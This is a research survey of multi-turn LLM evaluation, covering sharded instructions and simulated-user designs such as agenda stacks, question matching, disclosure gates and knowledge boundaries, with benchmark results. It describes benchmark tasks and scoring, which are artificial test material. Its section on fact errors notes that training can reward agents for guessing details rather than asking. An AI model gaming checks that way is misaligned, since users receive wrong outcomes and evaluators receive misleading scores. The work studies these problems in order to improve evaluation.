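Using a small model as the user probably explains little of the loss, because GPT-4o-mini only has to pick a shard and reword it. When Laban and Hayashi inspected simulated conversations by hand, about 96% of user messages conveyed exactly one shard, and errors put the tested model at a disadvantage in about 2% of conversations. The caption and summary tasks are stronger evidence, because the software can deliver their shards directly, without a language model playing the user, and scores still fell by about a third.

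### A rival explanation: misread intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but attribute it to a misunderstanding between the user and the model. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model that receives part of a request guesses what a typical user would want. When the user adds another fact without objecting, the model treats this as approval of its guess, although the user meant it as a correction. On this account, the model can do the task but has misunderstood what the task is, and neither a larger model nor more training would be enough to fix that.

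To test the idea, Liu and colleagues put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the model under test. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows a short list of rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the successful single-message versions of the same tasks. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the average scores were:

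| Model | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the loss for each model. Forgetting seems to cause only a small part of the loss, because a memory system that stored the user's facts and retrieved them when relevant raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5. Liu and colleagues also rearranged the shards into a logical order, so a confusing sequence can't have caused the drop in their runs.

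These results don't fully support the theory. Part of it depends on users leaving out information that no model could recover by reasoning. But by the end of a full sharded conversation the user has stated everything, and the mediator works from that same transcript. The recap condition, which also put all the facts into one message but had no rules about how users express themselves, closed about half the gap. So the mediator may help mainly by gathering the facts in one place and leaving out the model's own bad guesses. One of its rules is to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies.

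Liu and colleagues also report a relative loss of about 60% in all the models of the original experiment, and they take this as a sign that a shared picture of the average user misleads them all. This looks like a misreading, because the models kept about 61% of their scores and lost 39%. The share kept ranged from 50% to 66%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the bad-guesses explanation more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 2,973 finished sharded conversations, replaced every reply by the tested model except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, while sharding had lowered the same models' scores by between 0.14 and 0.22.

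The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Deleting the model's earlier replies raised scores for function calls by 0.223 but lowered scores for code by 0.133, presumably because an early draft of a program often contains work worth keeping. On tasks graded right or wrong, the deletion turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. A model's earlier replies clearly can mislead it, but deleting them all is a poor solution, and they don't explain most of the loss.

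### Whether the gap has narrowed

General-purpose models have improved somewhat since the first experiment, and small models trained for sharded conversations have improved a great deal. According to Kamath and colleagues, the ICLR award committee discussed the paper's "dated models" and decided that its conclusions still applied. Laban's team then repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onwards. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, as The Decoder reported in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python code.

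Liu and colleagues report less encouraging results for GPT-5.2. Its average fell from just over 90% to 48.5%, a larger relative loss than GPT-4o-mini's, and its result on code fell from 83.2% to 39.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the progress on Python that Laban's team saw, though differences in set-up may explain the discrepancy.

The size of the gap depends on the experimental set-up. GPT-4o lost about 28 points across the six tasks in the original experiment but 19 in the rerun by Li and colleagues, who ran each conversation once at temperature zero and scored only the last answer. It is therefore safer to compare models within a single study. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1. The loss for Luna, the newer OpenAI model, was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which is a limited improvement. Grok 4.5 scored best on complete instructions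 but didn't have the smallest loss, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee a smaller loss in conversation.

On some tasks, spreading an instruction over several turns does little harm. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on sharded questions, with and without a search system to fetch relevant texts. Without search, delivering the shards over several turns instead of in one message lowered scores by just 1.5 points. With search, the rewording lowered scores, but the extra turns partly made up for it because the system could search again on each turn.

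Training has had a much larger effect. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, start from the fact that the same model does well when it sees all the shards together, so it can act as its own teacher. They first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to wait, or to ask for a specific missing fact, until it has what it needs. In the second stage, one copy of the model reads the shards as a single list and writes an answer, while a second copy goes through the conversation turn by turn. Training then adjusts the second copy to reduce

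L = (1/n) Σ JS(p_list, p_turns),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, p_list and p_turns are the two copies' probabilities for the next token, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they agree.

This training closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths problems for five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching the 71.5% it had scored on the single list before training. The first stage, learning to wait, raised its score to 55.6%, which was less than half of the total gain. After a little extra training on function calls, the same model improved from 45.0% to 84.9% on them. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that training alone can't solve the problem, at least for a cooperative user who never changes their mind.

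In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a model's performance on sharded tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%, rewarding it both for correct answers and for holding back when it couldn't yet answer.

Manual review had limited the original collection to about 100 examples per task, too few for reinforcement learning. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to split GSM8K problems into shards and check them, guided by one to three worked examples. The model being trained keeps notes of at most 256 tokens. At each turn it sees the question, its notes and one new shard, then rewrites the notes. After the last shard, it answers from the question and the notes alone, and only that answer earns a reward.

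Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on sharded GSM8K problems from 19.9% to 79.9%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 37.0% to 87.7%. Some of this gain probably comes from learning to keep notes at all, which the untrained models had never practised. But the models trained to keep notes also beat models trained on the full conversation history by 15 to 36 points when both could read the whole history, so they had learned something more general about combining facts.

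However, Luo and colleagues use no simulated user in their training conversations. Software repeats the question every turn and delivers the next piece of the instruction regardless of what the model writes. A simulated customer who wants to exchange a jacket, if built this way, would repeat that request in every message and never answer a question.

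## Releasing information only when the agent earns it

A simulated user that reveals the next fact every turn gives the agent no reason to ask questions. Real customers mostly answer what they are asked, and they may say less to an agent that treats them badly. In several designs, therefore, what the simulated user reveals depends on how the agent behaves. The earliest of these used ordinary code, long before language models could simulate a customer.

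### A stack of things to say

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) wanted to train a spoken dialogue system to help people find bars, hotels and restaurants, but they had no recorded conversations to train it on. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, they describe the simulated user they built instead, which has a goal and an agenda. The goal covers what the user wants, such as a central bar that serves beer, and what the user needs to find out, such as its phone number. The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to say, with the most urgent on top and "goodbye" at the bottom.

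At each turn, the code removes the top n entries from the stack and combines them into the user's message. It draws n at random, usually a small number, and a larger n makes the user more forthcoming. When the system replies, the code pushes a new entry onto the stack for each point in the reply. The new entry might answer the system's question or correct its misunderstanding. The code then deletes duplicates and any requests that the system has already met.

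The jacket customer's first two turns could go like this:

| Step | What happens | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Code loads the customer's goal. | exchange a jacket; wants L; name; postcode; has M; goodbye |
| Customer's turn 1 | n = 1: "Hello, I'd like to exchange a jacket." | wants L; name; postcode; has M; goodbye |
| Agent's reply | The agent asks for the new size and the order number. Code pushes an answer to each and deletes the older "wants L". | no order number; wants L; name; postcode; has M; goodbye |
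| Customer's turn 2 | n = 2: "I don't have the order number. I'd like an L." | name; postcode; has M; goodbye |

If n had been 1 on the second turn, the customer would have held the size back for a later turn. The gift card isn't on the stack yet, but a rule can push it there when the agent reports that L is sold out. The customer will then ask for the gift card whether or not the agent asks about refunds.

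The stack also keeps emptying if the agent asks nothing, so questions affect the order of release more than the amount. The goal itself can change too. In Schatzmann and colleagues' sample dialogue, the system asks about price and the user wants something cheap, although the original goal didn't mention price. The model allows code to add a constraint like this during the conversation. The code has a record of the change, but a final-state check would have to use the updated goal.

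The system learned from 60,000 simulated dialogues, and its performance levelled off after about 25,000. Forty people then held 160 conversations with it, and it recommended a suitable venue in 90.6% of them, even though the speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%. The simulated user's probabilities were all guesses set by hand. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* then trained the simulated user model on real conversations.

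This simulated user works with symbols, such as inform(drinks = beer), and needs the system's replies in the same form. Today's agents write free text, so something has to recognise that "What are we swapping it for?" is a question about size. Two benchmarks from November 2026 use a language model for this.

### Answering only the question asked

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) built VagueBench by removing information from real requests to a commercial AI assistant. In one example, a user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 per person and ideally with a private room. The agent sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". It has no tools, and on each of up to ten turns it can either ask a question or give its answer.

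The simulated user's prompt lists each hidden item with the topics that should trigger it and a short reply. The language model GLM-5.1 plays the user under five rules:

- A question that matches a hidden item in meaning, whatever its wording, releases that item.
- A question that matches nothing gets a stock deflection, such as "I haven't decided yet".
- The user volunteers nothing.
- Each item counts only once. If the agent asks again, the user repeats the answer or points out that it has already given it.
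- A question that matches several items releases all of them.

Let Hₜ be the set of items still hidden after turn t, Kₜ the set already released, and M(qₜ) the set of items that match the agent's question qₜ. The items released at turn t are

Rₜ = M(qₜ) ∩ Hₜ₋₁,

and the two sets then become

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ \ Rₜ and Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ ∪ Rₜ.

After the jacket customer's opening request, six items are still hidden. If the agent asks "What are your name and postcode?", the customer reveals two of them. If it asks "Do you have a loyalty card?", the customer reveals none. In sharded simulation, the customer would have revealed one item in response to each question.

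Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 250 requests, each in a complete version and two vague ones. The less vague version hides what the user wants done but keeps the details, and the vaguer one also removes most of the details. No model stopped to ask about more than 11% of the vague requests. GPT-5.4 asked about 1.6% of the less vague requests and 10.8% of the vaguer ones.

Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of a sample of 100 vague requests called for a question. But they could see the complete request beside the vague one, which made any missing information obvious. The scoring also counts a reply that attempts the task as an answer, even if it ends with a question. The low figures therefore show only that models rarely ask a question instead of attempting the task.

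Telling a model it may ask questions didn't teach it when to ask. With such a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B asked on 38.4% of the less vague requests and 47.2% of the vaguer ones, but also on 42.8% of the complete requests.

Training worked much better. Zhang and colleagues tracked each conversation's progress by the set of items released so far, so they could map the possible states in advance and merge conversations that reached the same set by different routes. At each state, GLM-5.1 proposed several questions, and the training method scored each one by the items it released and by how fully the agent could answer later. Training did not require running a simulated user. The trained Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on 88.4% and 91.2% of the two kinds of vague request and on only 5.2% of the complete ones. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best paths through the map achieved most of this improvement,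 with rates of 82.0%, 85.6% and 6.4%.

Better questions also helped the model complete tasks. On MultiWOZ bookings, which were not in the training data, its success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7%, still below the 39.9% that GPT-5.4 reached without the training.

### One prompt for answers and another for new requests

*ToolTurns* gives agents tools as well as a vague opening request. In one of its 2,620 problems, the user asks when a big game they have heard about is, but withholds four details: NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. The simulated user has one prompt for answers and another for follow-ups, and only the prompt for answers includes the withheld details. Twice in each dialogue, the simulated user uses the follow-up prompt to write a related request that a single tool call should satisfy.

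Using separate prompts keeps the next request out of the answers to the current one, but it doesn't control how many details each answer reveals. The answer prompt asks for relevant details, though it also tells the model that real users "Often provide more information than strictly necessary". When Google's Gemma 4 asked which sport or game the user meant, the simulated user's reply contained all four withheld details. GPT-4o-mini reported an unrelated playoff game without asking, and the user's correction supplied the same four details anyway.

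A second model call checks each of the simulated user's messages for eleven faults, such as repetition and ignored questions, and rewrites those that fail. It does not check whether the message releases details too early. In a separate test on 1,272 messages, the checker flagged 43%, mostly for reusing a sentence pattern. People preferred the rewritten message in 76 of 120 pairs, but when a reused pattern was the only fault, their preference was not clearly different from chance.

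Agents that messaged the user more often did not do better:

| Agent | Messages to the user per dialogue | Requests completed | Dialogues with all three completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.29 | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.92 | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 57.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 56.3% | 26.0% |

The message counts are an imperfect measure of how many questions a model asked, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes used a message to deliver an answer. GPT-5.4-mini handled 28.3% of the opening requests without consulting any data source and succeeded on only 44.3% of those.

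All nine agents in the test scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening request. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, since the model that judges success receives only the tool results for the current request. In one case it marked a wallet balance reported by Gemma 4 as fabricated, although a tool had returned that balance one request earlier.

### Gates that open when the agent behaves well

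A simulated user that answers every matching question lets an agent collect information by reciting a long list of questions. This can be an efficient way to serve a customer in a shop, though it may be tiresome. In a conversation about something painful, such a user rewards the wrong skill, because people don't usually confide in someone who is working through a checklist. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* that tests with overly cooperative users can't distinguish an agent that asks many questions from one that makes the user willing to talk.

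*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests 28 agents as AI companions. Its simulated user has a disclosure gate, which releases information depending on how the agent treats the user. The agent's job is to provide emotional support, and it involves no tools or orders.

The hidden record sorts its items into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. There are five gates in a fixed order, numbered here from 0 to 4:

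- **0, opening:** always open
- **1, asked or natural:** the agent has asked a relevant open question, or the topic has come up by itself
- **2, felt heard:** the agent has accurately described what the user feels, without judging or rushing to advise
- **3, felt safe:** the agent has kept this up for at least two exchanges
- **4, deep trust:** the user has revealed a feeling and the agent has neither avoided it nor lectured

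At levels 0 and 1, only surface facts can come out. Levels 2 and 3 add feelings, and level 4 adds deep vulnerabilities. After each reply by the agent, the level changes as follows:

| The agent's reply | New level |
|---|---|
| describes the user's feeling accurately | at least 2 |
| continues to listen steadily, without an agenda | at least 3, if the level was already 2 or more |
| stays steady after a painful disclosure | 4, if the level was already 3 or more |
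| maintains the warmth without a new advance | unchanged |
| rushes into advice | unchanged |
| is bland: a platitude, a change of subject or a practical question | at most 1 |
| touches one of the user's sore points | one lower |
| judges or lectures | one lower |

One persona is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet possible husbands. She can complain about this straight away. If the agent recognises how tiring the pressure is, the level rises to 2, and she may admit that she would like a partner. If the agent keeps listening well, she may mention that her last partner left her. At level 4 she could reveal her fear that nobody will ever want her, although her record marks this as something she may never say. If the agent instead argues that her parents mean well, it touches a sore point, the level falls by one, and she hides her wish for a partner behind a joke.

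This closes the checklist loophole. Practical questions count as bland, so an agent that asks nothing else never gets past the surface facts. Friendliness alone doesn't open a gate either. In an example from CompanionBench, a woman is afraid of getting married. The warmest-sounding of three replies assures her that she and her fiancé will be very happy, but it closes a gate because she dreads being told that she is overthinking.

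The penalties are less convincing. At level 4, a platitude drops the user to level 1, and the agent needs three good replies to recover, while a lecture drops the user only to level 3, and the agent needs one. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rule for bland replies themselves and that no theory supports it.

### Audits and ablations of the gate

When Liu, He and colleagues generated training dialogues, one model labelled each of the agent's replies, and code updated the level. The finished simulator runs without that model or code. It is given the hidden record and a description of each gate, and must decide whether the agent has earned an item. Afterwards, a judge model labels the agent's replies, and code replays the levels to find items that were released too early.

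The main audit has each persona talk once with a supportive agent and once with an agent that provokes and lectures. The contrast is the share of personas who reveal at least a feeling to the supportive agent, minus the share who do so with the provoking one. A user that confides in everyone scores 0, and so does one that confides in nobody. The English results were:

| Simulated user | Contrast | Revealed a deep vulnerability to the provoking agent |
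|---|---|---|
| 235-billion-parameter model, untrained | 0.14 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.37 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.60 | 8% |
| Trained simulator, three versions | 0.59 to 0.68 | 3% to 5% |

GPT-5.3 came close to the trained simulator just by following the prompt, but its contrast fell to 0.36 when Liu, He and colleagues deleted the gate descriptions and the notes on which gate each item belonged to. The same deletion made no detectable difference to a trained simulator with 35 billion parameters.

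The trained simulators learned the behaviour from synthetic dialogues that kept the persona the same and varied how the agent behaved. In Chinese, a simulator trained only on these dialogues had a contrast of 0.61, compared with 0.08 for one trained only on real conversations. The real conversations had few examples to learn from, because raters judged the companion's performance good in only 2.28% of them.

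Another experiment tested whether the gate affects how agents rank. Liu, He and colleagues trained pairs of simulators, one with the gate information and one without, and used each simulator to rank the same 12 agents. Agents' ranks differed by up to three places between the two simulators in a pair. Re-running the benchmark's existing simulator with a new random seed moved agents by only one place, so the team concluded that the gate affects the ranking.

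That comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs. Re-running a finished simulator with a new seed shows how much that one model varies, but the paired simulators were trained separately. The result was also reversed at the smaller size. The 35-billion-parameter simulator trained without gate information agreed better with the benchmark's existing ranking (a correlation of 0.923) than the one trained with it (0.853). At 122 billion parameters, the correlation was higher with gate information (0.993) than without it (0.888). Retraining may therefore explain some of the differences in correlation.

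When the simulated user was GPT-5.1 with a prompt, the ranking of the 12 agents stayed nearly the same (correlation 0.972), but all of their scores rose by about half a point. Scores from tests with different simulated users are therefore not comparable, even when the rankings agree.

The gate only partly matches how real people behave. In 999 real conversations, people tended to reveal deep material after the agent had done what the gate requires. But how often the agent did this didn't reliably predict how much a person eventually revealed. An apparent link shrank to within the margin of error when separate model calls labelled the two sides of the conversation.

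CompanionBench had each agent talk to 500 personas for 20 turns, in both Chinese and English. In English, the share of an agent's replies that earned an advance ranged from 4% to 43%, but average depth ranged only from 0.96 to 1.33, where 1 means feelings and 2 means deep vulnerabilities. GPT-4o earned an advance with 12.3% of its replies and reached 1.16, while GPT-5.4 earned one with 43.3% and reached 1.28. This is probably because one accurate description of a feeling is enough to unlock depth 1, and most agents manage that at some point in 20 turns. The share of replies that earn an advance separates agents better, but its correlation with the benchmark's ordinary quality ranking is 0.94, so it adds little to that ranking.

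### Vague questions, unasked items and wrong matches

The release rules differ most when the agent's question is broad, when no question would lead to an item, or when the software misreads what the agent wrote:

| Release rule | Broad question | Item no agent asks about | Misread message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | the next entries come out anyway | comes out when it reaches the top | the wrong item may come out first |
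| Matching question | often a deflection | stays hidden | a deflection, or an item released by accident |
| ToolTurns answer prompt | may bring out everything | may come out with another answer | a later reply may still supply the item |
| Gates | surface facts only, unless the agent has earned more | may come out once its layer is open | may open or close a whole layer |

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the question "any requirements for your meal?" matches only the business occasion, so the simulated user doesn't mention the budget or the private room, although many diners would at that point. If the jacket shop's agent asks "Is there anything else I should know?", a simulated user with strict matching may also deflect, even though the customer has a firm wish about refunds. An agent trained with such a user could learn to avoid broad questions that work well with people.

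A good agent will ask about the gift card eventually, but not about the customer's wish to cancel another order. A simulated user that volunteers nothing will never mention that wish, and MultiVerse's simulated user has the same limitation. Code can push such an item onto a stack, or a second prompt can introduce it once the first request is finished.

A missed match can mislead the agent as well as withhold an answer, because some of VagueBench's deflections are false when the user has a preference. Suppose the agent asks "How should we settle this if we can't swap it?" and the model fails to connect the question with the gift card. The customer might reply "you decide for me". The agent then refunds the credit card and fails the final-state check, even though it asked the right question. A reply such as "What do you mean?" would at least prompt the agent to rephrase. The model could also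 make the opposite mistake, treating "Was the jacket a gift?" as a question about the gift card and giving the agent credit for information it never asked for.

Zhang and colleagues checked three parts of their method against human judgement, including which items a simulated user's reply had disclosed. None of these checks covered how questions are matched to hidden items, and every release depends on that match.

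For the gates, the equivalent step is labelling the agent's replies, which is unreliable. Two judge models agreed on which of the eight labels to use for only 50.9% of 3,000 turns. At level 4, mislabelling one warm reply as bland drops the level to 1, and the audit would then count the user's next deep disclosure as premature. The layers are also uncertain. When five people sorted 145 items into three layers by depth, their majority vote matched the record on only 35% of the items labelled as deep vulnerabilities. Random guessing would match 33%.

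## Keeping the simulated user from inventing facts

Stacks, matching questions and gates all determine which items a simulated user may reveal, but the agent can also ask for details that aren't in the hidden task record. The shop's agent might ask for the jacket's colour, the date of purchase or the last four digits of a credit card. The simulated user should usually reply with some form of "I don't know", but a language model generates plausible text and may invent an answer, such as an order number that isn't in the record.

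Gradual release gives the model more chances to make this mistake. The agent asked the jacket customer who explained everything at once one question and the customer who held back five, and any of the extra questions could have been about something missing from the record. The release rule adds to the pressure to answer anyway, since the simulated user is supposed to provide what the agent needs.

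A fact can be unavailable because the customer doesn't have it, as with the order number, which the record lists as unknown. It can also be missing only because nobody wrote it down, as with the jacket's colour and its fit across the shoulders.

### Four ways to get a fact wrong

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated user for customer-service tasks and a list of errors for judging such users. Four of the errors concern facts: inventing details, mixing up details that belong to different things, confirming something without grounds, and pretending not to know.

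A run can still pass the final-state check after the simulated user makes up an order number. If the lookup returns nothing, a good agent will search by name and postcode instead. But the run is a poor training example, because a model trained on it will practise looking up an order number that doesn't exist.

Mixing up details does more direct damage. Suppose the customer wants to exchange a jacket for a size L and a shirt for a size S. If the simulated user swaps the sizes, an agent that does exactly as asked will fail the check. In reinforcement learning, that failure makes the agent's correct choices less likely in future.

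False confirmation is harder to notice. When L turns out to be unavailable, the agent might write, "You paid by credit card, so you'd like the refund there, right?" The record specifies the gift card, but a compliant simulated user says yes. The check then fails the agent, even though it asked for consent and got it. Training can also reward guessing instead of asking, because a run passes if the agent proposes a detail that the record lacks, the simulated user agrees, and the guess happens to fit the expected end state.

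The simulated user can also make the opposite error and deny a fact that the record contains. For example, the customer in the record wants the gift card, but the simulated user tells the agent to decide. An agent that often gets such answers in training learns that questions are useless. A prompt that warns too strongly against inventing facts can cause this error.

A final-state check misses many of these errors. Zheng and colleagues found at least one violation by the user in 48.1% to 60.6% of successful runs with five simpler simulated users, and in 33.6% with their own design. These figures cover every type of violation on their list, including information revealed too early, so inventions account for only part of them. Still, a developer who keeps every successful run as training data will keep many in which the simulated user committed a violation.

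Some of the simulated user's false statements are deliberate. In one *AppWorld-UL* task (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), the user asks the agent to return everything in their last 32 orders. When the agent points out that there aren't that many, the user apologises and changes the number to four. The record contains both the mistake and its correction, so the user isn't inventing facts, and the task can fairly test whether the agent notices the mistake.

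### Telling the user what it doesn't know

The τ-bench prompt forbids made-up details, and EHR-ChatQA adds a second model that checks each draft. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) includes an early attempt to remove the reason for inventing details. It tests agents on errands for a user, such as sending messages and setting reminders. In one scenario, the user wanted to postpone a reminder until 5 p.m. the next day. When the agent asked for more detail about the reminder, the simulated user, played by GPT-4o, said it was about a doctor's appointment, which was not in its instructions.

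Lu and colleagues added a "knowledge boundary" to the prompt, listing what the user does and doesn't know. For this scenario, the boundary includes the text of the reminder, which is about buying a dress. It also tells the user not to reveal the text and states that the user has no further information. The model can then recognise the right reminder when the agent finds it, but it could also leak the text to the agent.

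The team also added sample dialogues that the agent can't see. In one of them, the agent asks about the reminder and the user replies, "I don't have more info". The two additions had different effects:

| Prompt for the simulated user | Conversations with an invention | Conversations with another broken instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| Goal and knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
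| Goal, boundary and sample dialogues | 6.97% | 0.77% |

The boundary reduced inventions by more than a third. The sample dialogues reduced them only slightly further, but nearly eliminated other failures, such as the simulated user starting to behave like the assistant. Lu and colleagues report that people annotated 1,032 conversations for this comparison, but all six percentages match whole numbers out of 129, so there may have been only 129 distinct cases. If so, the drop from 7.75% to 6.97% is a difference of one case.

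With the full prompt, the simulated user's total error rate was about 8% whether the agent ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the errors should have affected these three agents about equally. They could still have lowered all the scores. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user still invented a significant amount. Its only tool ended the conversation, and they suggest that more tools might help.

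### Letting the user look things up

*τ²-Bench*, by Barres, Dong and colleagues, gives the customer in its phone-support tasks a simulated phone, with 15 functions for reading the phone's state and 15 for changing it. In one printed conversation, the customer finds that airplane mode is on and turns it off at the agent's request, but the phone still shows no signal. When the agent asks about the SIM card, the customer finds that the phone doesn't recognise it, takes it out and puts it back, and the signal returns.

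The customer doesn't have to make up any of these answers. The phone also protects against false confirmation, because the record includes an instruction to consider the problem solved only when the status bar shows a signal. If the agent said after the first step that everything was fixed, the customer could see from the status bar that it wasn't.

Under the prompt, the simulated user must not make up function results or call a function that the agent hasn't asked for. It must treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown or unavailable. If the scenario contains too little information to continue, it can end the conversation with a special signal instead of inventing or denying a fact. The signal can also alert the developer to a gap in the task.

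In the tasks without a phone, the separate list of unknown facts helps keep the simulated user from inventing answers. One shop customer wants to cancel an air purifier and may want a refund to a gift card. In the record, the customer doesn't remember their email address and doesn't know whether the shop allows partial cancellations or gift card refunds. The model can therefore answer the agent's likely questions without making up facts.

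Barres and colleagues based their error rates on an audit of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user. Two annotators reviewed each conversation turn by turn, with the user's instructions and the full trajectory in front of them. The errors, including the critical ones that made a task impossible, were of these kinds:

| Error by the simulated user | Shop (50 conversations) | Airline (100) | Phone support (50) |
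|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules on turns or format | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| Left out a required condition | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a detail | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Ended the conversation too early | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| **All errors** | **20** | **47** | **8** |
| Critical errors | 6 | 13 | 3 |

A caption in *τ²-Bench* reports no critical errors in phone support, but the table beneath it and the main text both give three.

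Only 17 of the 75 errors were inventions or misstatements, and 15 of those were in the airline tasks. They usually didn't affect the outcome because the agent could recover from them. Most of the critical errors came from missing conditions and early endings. A benchmark that only needs a fair pass or fail can therefore tolerate some invention, but training data contains every made-up detail the agent responded to.

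The simulated phone-support customers invented no facts, which fits the idea that looking things up helps. But the shop customers had no lookup functions and invented facts only twice in 50 conversations, so the evidence depends mainly on the comparison with the airline. The phone customers also have less to remember. In one typical record, the only facts about the customer are a name and a phone number. In all eight phone-support errors, the user sent the signal for a transfer to a human before the agent had made it.

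The method works for facts the customer could observe. The jacket customer could have a function that reads the size on the label or opens the shop's confirmation email, although the email would probably contain the order number and make the task easier. Preferences, such as whether the customer would accept a green jacket, have to be in the record because no function could look them up. Barres and colleagues had not yet extended the method to their shop and airline tasks.

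### Giving the user less to do

A simulated user that only answers questions has fewer chances to make mistakes than one that also manages the conversation. In *MultiVerse*, Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the user, and its role is to clarify the request. The typical task has one hidden item, so a reviewer can check the simulated user's replies against a very short list.

Besides answering questions, the simulated user may only correct a wrong value the agent states, and only if the agent hasn't yet acted on it or can still change what it did. If the shop's agent wrote, "I'll send you another M," the customer could reply that it should be an L. The model is less likely to confirm a wrong value because the prompt allows it to disagree.

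Human reviewers read 100 conversations in which the simulated user had replied at least once, drawn from runs with ten agent models. They found no violation of the user's guidelines in 97 of them. Given the sample size, the true share of conversations with a violation could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8.5%.

Chen and colleagues also restrict the simulated user to answering questions. Their 516 tasks involve nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. The record stores each hidden item as a question with its answer, such as which of two workout notes to attach to an email. Before replying, the model must state which stored question, if any, the agent's message matches. If none matches, it tells the agent to work it out, ask something else or give more details. The request for more details gives an agent that worded its question badly a reason to try again.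 The rest of the reply is riskier because an agent could take it as permission to guess.

The team reviewed 312 replies to an agent running on GPT-5.5 and judged whether a person with the same knowledge would have answered similarly. They found four wrong replies, or 1.3%. The review covered only tasks with one type of interaction, most of which have a single stored question. It left out the harder tasks, which combine several types and average 2.5 questions.

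Chen and colleagues then kept the agent the same and changed the model playing the user. The agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. The highest and lowest scores are 5.3 points apart, which is more than the 2.9 points by which the GPT-5.5 agent beat one running on GLM 5.1 in the main results. Two laboratories that used different simulated users could therefore rank these agents differently. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.2 points and conclude that the choice of model matters little. Some of the spread may be chance, because the agent's choices vary from run to run.

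The simulated user also directly affects these scores. To succeed, the agent must complete the task and ask every necessary question, and the simulated user's matching determines which questions count as asked. The agent can therefore lose the point because of a missed match, even if it guesses the right answer.

### An agenda and a fact check

The simulated user built by Zheng and colleagues revives the stack of Schatzmann and colleagues and lets a language model operate it. The process has three steps:

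1. Before the conversation, GPT-5.1 converts the written task into a structured record of fixed facts, requests and conditional wishes. Another model call compares the result with the original text and can ask for corrections, with up to five attempts in total.
2. After each message from the agent, a model updates the stack. It can add an entry, remove the top one, change one whose condition has come true, or leave everything as it is. Ordinary code carries out the changes.
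3. A separate call writes the user's next message from the updated stack.

When the shop's agent asks for the order number, the model adds an entry such as "say that I don't have it", and the next call puts this into words. When the agent reports that L is sold out, the model replaces the exchange request with a request for a refund to the gift card.

The team checks facts only when training smaller models to do the same job. GPT-5.1 checks each stack update and message for soundness, faithfulness and adherence to the user's instructions. A stack update is faithful only if every specific value in it comes from the record or the conversation. The simulated user's private reasoning doesn't count as evidence, so the model can't make up an order number in its reasoning and then cite that reasoning as the source.

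For supervised fine-tuning, the team keeps only steps that pass every check. Reinforcement learning uses the reward

R = 3 / (1/S + 1/F + 1/A),

where S, F and A are the shares of checks passed for soundness, faithfulness and adherence. This average gives extra weight to the lowest of the three, but the penalty for one invention is still mild. Faithfulness in a stack update consists of three yes-or-no checks, so an update that invents a value and passes everything else has F = 2/3 and earns a reward of 0.86.

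On a corrected version of the *τ²-Bench* shop tasks, a judge model found these error rates for users that relied on prompts alone:

| Error | τ²-Bench prompt | Same approach with private reasoning before each reply | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up a detail | 16.1% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Mixed up details | 3.9% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Confirmed without grounds | 8.0% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Pretended not to know | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
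| Revealed or accepted something against its instructions | 44.8% | 46.4% | 21.7% |

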